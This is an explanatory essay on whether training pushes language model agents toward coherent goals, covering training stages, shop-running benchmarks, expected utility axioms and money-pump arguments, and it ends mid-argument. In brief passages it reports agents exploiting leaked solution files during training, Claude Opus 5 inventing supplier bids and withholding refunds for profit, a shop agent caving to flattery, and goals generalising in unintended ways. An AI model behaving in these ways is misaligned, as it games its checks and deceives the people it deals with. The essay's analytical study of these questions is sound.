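# Which training pressures push language model agents toward coherent goals

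## Background: how language model agents are trained, and the question about their goals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop, where it takes an action, such as searching the web or sending an email, sees the result and continues working on its task. These agents now write software, do research and run simulated businesses over thousands of steps. People often describe them as having goals, and some argue that any sufficiently capable agent must come to act as if it pursued one consistent goal. Whether training pushes language model agents in that direction depends on what the training rewards.

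Suppose a company gives an agent $1,000 and the login to a small online shop, and tells it to run the shop for a month and finish with as much money as possible. The agent picks products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and decides on refunds. A rollout is one complete run of this task, from the first instruction to the last action on day 30.

Researchers have tested agents on tasks similar to this example. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents started with ¥100,000 and ran a shop on a Chinese online marketplace for a simulated year. The best of 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with about ¥1.43 million on average, while four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a similar year-long test, the best agent reached 27.3% of the average final assets of three people who had never run an online shop. So current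 agents can keep a shop going for a long time, but their results vary widely.

Profit alone does not show whether an agent has a goal. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with a simple program that ran the same network of vending machines by fixed rules, using a textbook formula for stock levels. The program earned more than four of the five agents. It does not forecast its final balance, and its success reflects the aims of the people who wrote the rules. An agent could also aim at profit and be bad at earning it.

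A more useful test is how the agent selects its actions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) count a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. By that standard, the shop agent has its final balance as a goal if it picks actions for their predicted effect on the balance, on day 25 as well as on day 2. It might instead be trying to please whoever wrote to it last, or to do what a competent shopkeeper would do. It might also have no goal in this sense, only habits such as answering politely and reordering when stock runs low. For most of the month, all of these would look the same from outside. The agent's behaviour would differ between them in unusual moments, for example when the shop owes a refund that nobody would notice if it went unpaid.

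### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each of which rewards something different, and do not write a goal into it. A training pressure is a feature of training that makes a disposition more common because of the behaviour the disposition produces.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this stage in unusual detail for a family of open models. The largest model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, some of it machine-generated. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, regardless of what happens in the world after the text ends.

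Human writing is full of people pursuing aims, however, and a model that tracks what a shopkeeper wants will better predict the shopkeeper's next email. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose text they continue. A pretrained model can therefore write as a hard bargainer or a pushover, depending on the text it has been given. For the shop agent, this stage supplies many aims to imitate and no obvious reason to settle on one. Imitation may also teach it how agents behave. The K2-Horizon developers, for example, added records of agents at work to the later, more carefully selected training text before they rewarded the model for any result.

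Next, developers usually turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token training on requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well with it. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The judge can follow a written standard. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the company aims this part of training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it also pays workers to select preferred responses.

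This stage may have given the shop agent a strong pull toward pleasing the person it is talking to. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into repeated discounts, it gave some goods away, and the shop lost money. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and better tools, still with no special training in shopkeeping. Business improved, but the eagerness to please remained, and the company again suspected the helpfulness training. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody ran the same shop with a model that had skipped that training.

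Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour more likely when the final result scores well. The K2-Horizon developers had their model act in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a program called a verifier scored the outcome. The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If r is the score of one rollout, its advantage is

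advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

In the shop example, four rollouts start from the same instruction, and two end with $1,200 and two with $800. The average is $1,000 and the standard deviation is $200, so the better pair gets an advantage of +1 and the worse pair −1. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in the better rollouts more likely and those it wrote in the worse ones less likely. It leaves out text from the environment, such as suppliers' replies. If all four shops had ended with the same balance, the model would have learned nothing from the group, and the developers would have discarded it.

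The agent receives a single reward for the whole month, so a foolish purchase on day 4 gets credit if the month ends well. It takes many rollouts to separate the actions that help from those that happened to be present. The reward also doesn't depend on why the agent acted as it did. Careful planning for profit and a lucky habit earn the same reward if they produce the same balance. Cheating may earn it too, because a verifier that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a copied solution from an original one. During K2-Horizon's training, for example, a misconfigured access token temporarily gave agents a way into private files that contained solutions to their tasks.

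The order of these stages varies. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, another open model: pretraining and its extensions, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team ran reinforcement learning first and finished its largest model with supervised fine-tuning. It trained separate copies on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them into one model. None of the copies was trained on shopkeeping, so an agent built on such a model would bring whatever dispositions it had picked up on other work to the shop.

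The finished model still only produces text. To make it an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, plans and helper models. The scaffold in E-Commerce Bench supplies 18 tools, stores up to 20 notes, and deletes the oldest messages when the record grows too long. It also delivers the shop agent's instruction, which is a possible source of a goal from outside training. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a simulated vending machine for a year, and their prompt includes the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". An agent that works steadily toward a high balance may be following that instruction, and might work just as steadily toward something else if the prompt changed.

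### Preference, utility and expected utility

Economists and decision theorists describe an agent that consistently pursues one thing as an expected utility maximiser. An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

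Suppose the shop has one free place on its front page and two products to fill it. A phone case will bring in a sure $40. A novelty lamp has a 50% chance of bringing in $100 and a 50% chance of bringing in nothing. If the agent's utility is the number of dollars, the case has a utility of 40 and the lamp has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent picks the lamp. If instead its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The case then has a utility of about 6.3 and the lamp has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent picks the case. Neither agent has made a mistake, since both maximise expected utility but value money differently.

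The instruction to finish with as much money as possible does not settle which of them the company wanted, because it ranks guaranteed amounts but does not specify an attitude to risk. Benchmarks often specify one through their scoring. Shi and colleagues, for example, define the objective of MerchantBench as the expected value of final net assets, and by that standard the lamp is the right choice.

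An observer can therefore learn very little from a single choice about an agent's utility function, or whether it has one, but can learn more from a pattern of choices. Suppose the agent takes a sure $40 over the lamp on Monday and then, with nothing relevant changed, takes the lamp over a sure $45 on Tuesday. No single utility function that rises with money fits both choices. The axioms of expected utility theory are the conditions that choices must meet for some utility function to fit them.

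### Where the question came from

The claim that advanced AI systems will look like expected utility maximisers is older than language models. Much of the early writing on AI risk started from the textbook agent of classical AI research, in which designers specify an objective as the machine's utility function and the machine searches for the actions that best achieve it. Some writers went further and argued that a capable agent would end up looking like an expected utility maximiser however it was built, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values.

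AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that coherence arguments suggest some pressure toward consistency, and arguably toward goal-directed behaviour, in any system that has preferences. It denies that these arguments prove advanced AI must be consistent, and it does not settle how strong the pressure is.

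Language models don't fit the older picture well. Nobody specifies an objective for the finished agent. The model first learns to imitate a very large number of people who wanted different things, and training on rewards comes later. Ngo and colleagues object that most earlier arguments relied on abstract concepts with little connection to modern machine learning, and they restate the concern for a model pretrained on large amounts of data and then tuned on human feedback. They leave open to what extent existing models have goals of their own, but they expect planning toward internal goals to become much more common because it is often an efficient way to succeed at long tasks. When they first published this in 2022, they were mainly considering reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training on the outcomes of long agentic tasks, as in K2-Horizon, is closer to the conditions in which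 they expected goals to form.

### Why the answer matters

An agent with one stable, unintended goal fails differently from an agent whose aims shift. Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment that shows how an unintended goal can form. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently went on collecting keys it could no longer use. Its training had never separated the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening boxes. Greater skill would not have fixed this, because a better planner with the same goal would only have collected keys more reliably.

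Agents running a business can show the same one-sidedness. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 earned a then-record average of $11,182 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The test had told it to make more money than the other models, so its behavior is not evidence that training gave it this goal. It does show what an agent can do when it pursues one aim at the expense of other considerations, since all the misconduct served profit. If training had instilled such an aim, every copy of the model would have it, including copies in jobs where nobody had asked for profit.

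An agent whose aims shift acts less consistently. In Project Vend, the model announced a plan to abolish discount codes and was offering them again within days. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an AI that manages a real shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strayed much further from its task. It wrongly concluded that its orders had arrived, failed to restock the machine, declared the business closed, and then sent emails protesting that the daily fee was still being charged.

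The remedies also differ. One of the most effective changes in the second phase of Project Vend was a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. A checklist like that helps an agent that loses track of what it is doing, but an agent with a steady aim of its own could complete every item and still pursue that aim in situations the checklist doesn't cover.

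Trials before deployment could also miss these two problems for different reasons. An agent with shifting aims might run the shop well at first and go wrong in the third week, so its owners would need many long trials to learn how often that happens. An agent with a stable unintended goal could pass every trial, however long, in which its goal and its instructions led to the same actions, then fail the first time they conflicted.

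## Four meanings of a coherent goal

People who call an agent's goal coherent may have any of four properties in mind. The agent's choices may all fit one utility function, which is axiom coherence. They may stay the same when only the wording or order of the options changes, which is invariance. The agent may keep to one goal for the whole month in the shop, which is goal persistence. Or the same model may pursue one goal in all its unrelated jobs, whatever its instructions, which is a cross-context goal. Training could produce any of these without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. (Some researchers also use "incoherence" for a statistical property, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs.)

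### Axiom coherence

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved which patterns of preference fit a utility function. Their theorem uses four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

| Axiom | Condition | Example from the shop |
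|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. | Between $50 more profit and one fewer angry customer, the agent has a preference, or else is so evenly balanced that one extra dollar would tip it. |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. | The agent prefers phone cases to lamps and lamps to mugs, so it prefers cases to mugs. |
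| Continuity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. | The agent would give up a sure $1,000 for a chance of $2,000 if the risk of bankruptcy were small enough. |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead. | The agent prefers the case to the lamp, and still does if there is a 50% chance that the site will be down and neither will sell. |

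If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected value of u. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some u meets all four conditions.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome, say bankruptcy, gets a utility of 0, and the best, say $2,000, gets a utility of 1. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to the agent as a sure $1,000. If that gamble has a 70% chance of $2,000, then $1,000 has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets an observer swap any outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble. For example, an even chance of $1,000 or bankruptcy reduces to a 35% chance of $2,000 and a 65% chance of bankruptcy. Every lottery reduces this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with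 the higher chance.

This description is compact, since ten numbers determine the agent's preferences among ten outcomes, which form 45 pairs, and among the infinitely many lotteries over them. But the theorem does not imply that the agent calculates expected utilities or stores a utility function. It also places no limit on what the agent values, so a miser and a philanthropist could both satisfy the axioms.

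### Invariance, persistence and goals across contexts

The axioms apply to options, but an agent sees only descriptions of options. Suppose two suppliers email quotes to the shop agent, and it buys from the supplier whose email it reads first. Its choice depends on something irrelevant, so it lacks invariance. Someone has to decide what counts as irrelevant, and the answer can vary with the situation. The order of the emails would matter if the agent had promised to deal with suppliers first come, first served.

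Goal persistence means that the agent works toward the same thing throughout one rollout, on day 25 as on day 2, even if it does so badly. A cross-context goal is one that the model pursues across rollouts in different settings. For example, the same model might run the shop, fix code for a bank and answer questions about medication, and try to collect money for itself in all three jobs without being asked.

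The shop agent could have any one of these properties and lack another. If it works all month for a high balance but makes the inconsistent choices about the lamp on Monday and Tuesday, its goal persists but it lacks axiom coherence. It could also weigh risks consistently on any given day, but aim at profit in the first week and at good reviews in the second. It would then satisfy the axioms, which describe preferences at one time, without having a goal that lasts the month.

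The fixed-rule vending program has no goal but is still invariant, because it would place the same order however a supplier phrased an email. An agent that follows the instruction to finish with as much money as possible could have axiom coherence, invariance and goal persistence but no cross-context goal, because a new instruction would replace its aim. Conversely, a model could have a cross-context goal without goal persistence if it steered people toward its developer's products in thousands of short conversations but lost track of that aim a week into running a shop.

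### Hard cases

| Case | Axiom coherence | Invariance | Goal persistence | Cross-context goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, trivially | Yes | Only on a loose reading | No |
| Rock | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | No | No |
| Model that always picks the first option | Only as total indifference | No | No | No, only a habit |
| Agent that finishes every task and wants nothing between tasks | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | No |
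| Person who trades off many values well | Yes | Mostly | Not necessarily | Yes, several |

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that anyone studying agency should take simple systems such as thermostats seriously, even if sceptics are right that these only behave as if they were agents. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A thermostat set to 20°C will bring a room back to that temperature all winter, which looks like a persistent goal. But it makes no predictions and will keep calling for heat even if the boiler runs out of fuel, so it fails the stricter test of choosing actions for their predicted results.

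A model that always picks the first option takes A over B when A comes first, and B over A when B comes first. The only utility function over A and B that fits both choices gives them equal value, so the model counts as indifferent between them and, by the same reasoning, between any other two options. It also behaves the same way in every job, but that isn't enough for a cross-context goal because the habit doesn't aim at any result.

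The task-finishing agent gets its aim from each instruction and drops it when the task is done, so it has no cross-context goal of finishing tasks. Between tasks, it does not ask for more work, steer people toward easy tasks, or resist shutdown, as a model that cared about finishing tasks in general might.

The person with many values is the case most relevant to capable AI. Someone choosing between a job that pays $12,000 a month with 20 days' holiday and one that pays $15,000 with 10 has to weigh money against time. If they do so consistently, a single utility function of money and holiday can describe their choices. An agent can therefore have one utility function and still have many goals in the everyday sense.

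### Shah's triviality objection

A rock satisfies the axioms because an observer can always say that it is indifferent to everything, or that it likes lying where it is. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed that the same trick works for any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

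Over 100 steps, the agent's actual behaviour scores 100 and any other behaviour scores less, so the agent maximises U. The same is true of a robot that only twitches and of the vending agent that declared its business closed and then protested about the daily fee. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to what it actually causes and 0 to anything else.

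The trick is to describe outcomes very finely. The shop agent's choices about the lamp looked inconsistent because it treated the same gamble differently on two days. If "the lamp on Monday" and "the lamp on Tuesday" are different outcomes, the agent can value them differently without inconsistency. So the axioms constrain behaviour only once someone has decided which outcomes count as the same.

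Shah concluded that the theorem cannot show that an advanced AI will pursue goals, nor, by itself, that the AI will be dangerous. People often worry that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe, which is plausible if the function is about something like profit. But if the function is a long list of histories marked 1 or 0, one wrong entry might only lead to one badly worded email. Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but because of what people want and how they train models.

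The reply to Shah accepts that fitting a utility function proves nothing. It argues that if it is useful to model something as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. Whether that model is useful is a better question to ask about the shop agent than whether some utility function fits. To write down Shah's U, an observer must already know everything the agent would do, so U predicts nothing new. But an observer who knows that the agent is after a high balance can predict how it will treat a supplier it has never dealt with.

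### Restricting what the utility function is about

One way to give the axioms more content is to limit which outcomes the utility function may distinguish. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe a version by the researcher John Wentworth. It applies to a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. Wentworth counts a policy as coherent over the long term if some assignment of values to states fits it, with no payoffs along the way. Only the final state matters for its own sake, and an earlier state is worth as much as the best state the agent can reach from it:

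V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach next from S.

Some policies fail this test. Suppose the shop's stock on day 29 is all that affects how the month ends. On day 28, the agent stocks cases when it could have stocked lamps, lamps when it could have stocked mugs, and mugs when it could have stocked cases. Cases would then have to be worth more than lamps, lamps more than mugs, and mugs more than cases, which is impossible. The agent might be indifferent between all three, but with enough cycles like this one, it would have to be indifferent to everything. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which formalizes this idea for a world without chance, treats equal values for all final states as a special case, because every policy is then optimal.

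An agent can fail the test only if the description of a state leaves out how the agent got there. If the shop's final state includes its full message log, every possible month ends in a different state, so whatever the agent did was the only way to get there. The observer has to choose a coarser description, such as the bank balance, which means guessing what the agent cares about.

Restricting the utility function to final balances can also be too strict. Suppose the agent wants a high balance but refuses to cheat. It chooses $1,300 over $1,200 when it can reach either honestly, but chooses $1,200 when the only way to reach $1,300 is to withhold a refund. An observer who looked only at final balances would count the agent as incoherent, although it reversed its choice only to avoid cheating.

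### Comparing a policy with random ones

Another answer to Shah is to allow any utility function but ask how naturally it explains the behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) described a system either as a "device", by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by the function it optimises. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from behaviour alone, and illustrated the method with an object moving around a small grid.

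Xu and Rivera built on this by comparing two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a random action for every state. The other is to give every move a random reward between −1 and 1 and then find a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The goal-directedness G of a policy π is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

Twitching is optimal for some reward functions, as Shah showed, but those functions have to match the twitches closely. A policy that heads for the same place wherever it starts should be optimal for many more reward functions, so optimizing a randomly chosen reward function should produce such a policy more often than choosing actions at random does.

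Nobody can count all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio. They generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' rule gives G = q / (1 − q). A q of 0.5 gives a G of 1, which is no evidence either way, and a q of 0.9 gives a G of 9. They also use a version with sparse rewards, where only some moves earn anything. These rewards are simpler to specify, and an agent should have to look further ahead to do well at them. A shop task that rewards the agent on day 30 is closer to this version than one that gives it points for every email.

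The simplest test used 10,000 randomly generated worlds. Each had ten states and four actions, and in every state one action left the agent where it was. Half of the policies were optimal for sparse rewards and half were random. How often a policy stayed put best distinguished the two groups, followed by how many other states it could go on to reach. Policies with high scores kept moving and kept many states within reach, as earlier theoretical work on power-seeking had predicted. Combining measures improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the classifiers could not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every move. A classifier that relies so heavily on movement might also give a low score to an agent whose best plan is to wait.

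The same project tried the method on Taxi, a simple game in which a cab collects and delivers passengers. The classifier rated trained cabs as more goal-directed than copies the researchers had altered to get stuck in loops. But the ratings started to fall for cabs trained for more than about 10,000 rounds. It's hard to see why extra training would make a cab less goal-directed, so the classifier was probably picking up some side effect of the amount of training.

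Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of the answer and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity correctly ranked the copies by how many tokens they had learned from, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the density of a training signal has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity. It is weak evidence about goals, because all the copies were still learning to predict text.

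A related measure shows why doing well at an easy task is poor evidence that an agent is aiming at it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scored policies in a small grid world. As expected, the scores fell toward zero as the policies took more random actions. They also fell when extra goal squares made the task easier, even though the policies were still optimal. Similarly, an observer would learn little about the shop agent's goal from seeing it restock a popular product, since almost any shopkeeper would do the same.

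*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a single system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Xu and Rivera avoid part of this problem by defining their two classes exactly, but their score still depends on which random rewards they draw and how they describe the world. In practice, nobody can sample random policies in the same way for a month of shop emails, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of a text.

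### Must a coherent agent have a single goal?

Many arguments about AI risk are based on a stronger assumption than axiom coherence, that an agent has one simple, unchanging goal that governs everything it does. Some writers call this strong coherence. Others consider an agent coherent enough if it avoids working against its own aims, however many it has.

Critics of strong coherence point to people and animals. Evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet they came to value play, friendship and safety for their own sake, and to different degrees in different situations. The critics expect training to produce a similar patchwork in neural networks. Defenders reply that a capable agent would notice that its aims conflict and revise them into something closer to a utility function. The critics respond that this would sacrifice things the agent currently values, so it would have no reason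 to keep revising until it had a single goal. Defenders add that the agent might still build a successor with a single goal.

Xu and Rivera describe the same split among researchers. They also cite evidence that some deep networks work like collections of short, fairly independent paths, which would make it hard for such a network to run a long search for the best plan internally. This limit matters less for a language model agent, which can write down its reasoning and continue from it.

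The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives little support to strong coherence, since a utility function can have any number of inputs. But an agent does need some consistency to avoid waste. Suppose the shop agent cares about money and about happy customers. It spends $20 on a voucher to cheer up one customer, then saves $10 by refusing another customer a refund, which upsets that customer as much as the voucher pleased the first. If it had skipped the voucher and paid the refund, it would have had the same number of happy customers and $10 more.

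An agent that never missed a swap like this would act as if it put a single price on a happy customer, and its choices that month would come close to axiom coherence. But it would still have two goals, and its price could change the next month or in another job. So an argument that capable agents will stop wasting resources does not establish that they will have one fixed goal.

Current agents can fall short of even the weaker standard. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, for example, abolished discount codes and brought them back within days. Greater capability won't necessarily fix this. Google can do far more now than when it had ten employees, but its parts probably work together less smoothly. Removing every conflict takes effort that an agent could put into something else, and a shop agent that earns $50,000 a month loses little by contradicting itself over a $20 voucher.

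## Arguments that inconsistent preferences lead to sure losses

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and would pay a penny to swap any of these fruits for the one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a penny, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers a pear for the quince and another penny, then an apple for the pear and a third penny, and the agent accepts both times. It now has the fruit it began with and three fewer pennies. If its preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the cycle and take three more pennies each time.

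Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept its apple and its pennies.

Preferences that shift over time can cause the same kind of loss. The shop agent that took a sure $40 over the lamp on Monday, then the lamp over a sure $45 on Tuesday, would buy the lamp for $45 under its Tuesday preferences and sell it for $40 under its Monday ones, losing $5. Inconsistent beliefs are also costly. An agent that gives both rain and dry weather a 60% chance will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it stays dry. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

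### From money pumps to a claim about AI

Some writers on AI risk build a general argument on these examples:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will fit the choices of sufficiently advanced agents.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version of this argument in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a cycle of penny trades like the one above. He argues that an agent that cannot compare two goods is similarly vulnerable, because it would have no reason to object if he swapped them in whichever direction helped him take its money.

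The conclusion is only about axiom coherence, so Shah's objection applies to anyone who uses that conclusion to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals, gather resources or resist shutdown.

Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms. This doesn't imply that capable AI agents will satisfy them, because training might produce capable agents that are a little irrational.

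### Gustafsson's defence of the axioms

The most thorough defence of the link between the axioms and sure losses is Gustafsson's short book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson takes the axioms one at a time and looks for a money pump against any agent that violates each one.

He concedes that the basic pump fails against an agent that knows all the offers in advance. Such an agent can reason backwards from the last trade. If it ever held the pear, it would pay to get the apple back, so accepting the pear means ending up with the apple and three fewer pennies. The agent therefore makes the first trade and refuses the second. It ends up with a quince for a penny, which it prefers to the apple.

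Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The trader first asks for a penny to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a pear for the apple, and if it refuses again, a quince for the apple. The agent knows it would accept the quince, so turning down the pear would mean getting a quince, and it prefers the pear. Refusing to pay the penny would therefore mean getting a pear, and the agent would rather keep the apple and lose a penny. It pays, although it could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers. Here the agent pays because it foresees that its later choices will go against what it wants now. If its preferences don't change as it gets poorer, a longer series of offers can cost it more than $1 million.

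The agent might try to escape the argument by describing outcomes very finely, so that it can value "an apple I could have kept for free" differently from an ordinary apple. Gustafsson blocks this by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference.

Ruling out cycles does not guarantee transitivity, because an agent could prefer the apple to the pear and the pear to the quince but be indifferent between the apple and the quince. If it is indifferent, though, it should prefer the quince to the apple minus a penny. Since it still prefers the apple minus a penny to the pear, and the pear to the quince, its preferences now form a cycle that the trader can exploit.

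The money pump for independence uses gambles. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both. Now suppose the agent holds a ticket for the one-in-three chance of $3 million. The ticket has a two-in-three chance of surviving a draw, and if it survives, a coin flip decides whether it pays $3 million or nothing. A trader tells the agent that if the ticket survives the draw, it may swap the coin flip for a sure $1 million. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn its ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, the gamble it likes less. So it pays the trader now not to make the offer, although it could have kept the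 ticket for free by refusing the swap later.

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the extra bar. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and will pay as much to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. It gets very little for its money, but it gets something, so its loss isn't certain.

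The remaining axiom is completeness, which says that the agent can compare every pair of options. Gustafsson's arguments against cycles and for a weak form of independence don't require completeness, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the form of independence that expected utility theory needs all assume it.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the first step of the argument about AI is unsupported. Writers on AI risk often say that "coherence theorems" prove this step, but Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them do.

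The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and two related theorems, one by Leonard Savage and one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, do not mention losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking preferences to losses. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losses.

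An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always picks something when offered two options. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, so an extra dollar in either pot settles the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give them one. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness.

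A gap in an agent's preferences seems to expose it to a money pump. Suppose an agent running a shop has $50 in the till and can spend it on a gift basket for an angry customer. The agent prefers $50 to $49, but it cannot rank either sum against the basket, so it may spend the $50 on the basket. If the seller then offers to take the basket back for $49, the agent may accept, and it will have lost a dollar for nothing.

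Each trade was acceptable to the agent, but its preferences did not require it to make either one. Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option that is worse than one it has turned down. The agent turned down $50 when it bought the basket, so under this rule it refuses the $49 and keeps the basket. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, since it did not prefer $49 to the basket. The agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, could stop the fruit trader only by refusing a trade that it wants to make.

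Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule did cause a conflict. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between X, which is worse than A, and Y, which is worse than X. The rule forbids X, so the agent would have to take Y although it prefers X. But by transitivity Y is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than the one it turned down. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

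The rule requires an agent with gaps in its preferences to remember that it once had $50. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can avoid the trap even if it forgets every past offer, because no swap it accepts leaves it worse off. The need for memory could be a practical weakness for a language model agent whose scaffold deletes old messages.

Gaps also weaken the case for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers the apple to the pear and the pear to the quince, but has a gap between the apple and the quince. The agent need not prefer the quince even if choosing the apple means losing a penny, so Gustafsson's method of turning the preferences into a cycle fails. A trader could instead offer the agent a choice between the apple and the quince. If it picked the quince, the trader could charge it a penny to swap the quince for the pear and another to swap the pear for the apple, which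 it could have had for free. Thornley answers that an agent that knew about these offers would foresee the charges and take the apple at the start. The simple pump therefore rules out cycles, but it does not establish transitivity unless completeness is established first.

### Should an agent care about what it turned down?

Gustafsson had already built a stronger pump against gaps, one meant to force the agent to lose. In terms of the shop, the agent has $50 and will get up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

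1. Pay $1 to end the offers, leaving $49.
2. Pay $2 to end the offers, leaving $48.
3. Swap the $50 for the gift basket.
4. Swap the $50 for a slightly smaller basket.

The agent cannot rank any of these sums against either basket. It also won't turn down an option if doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better.

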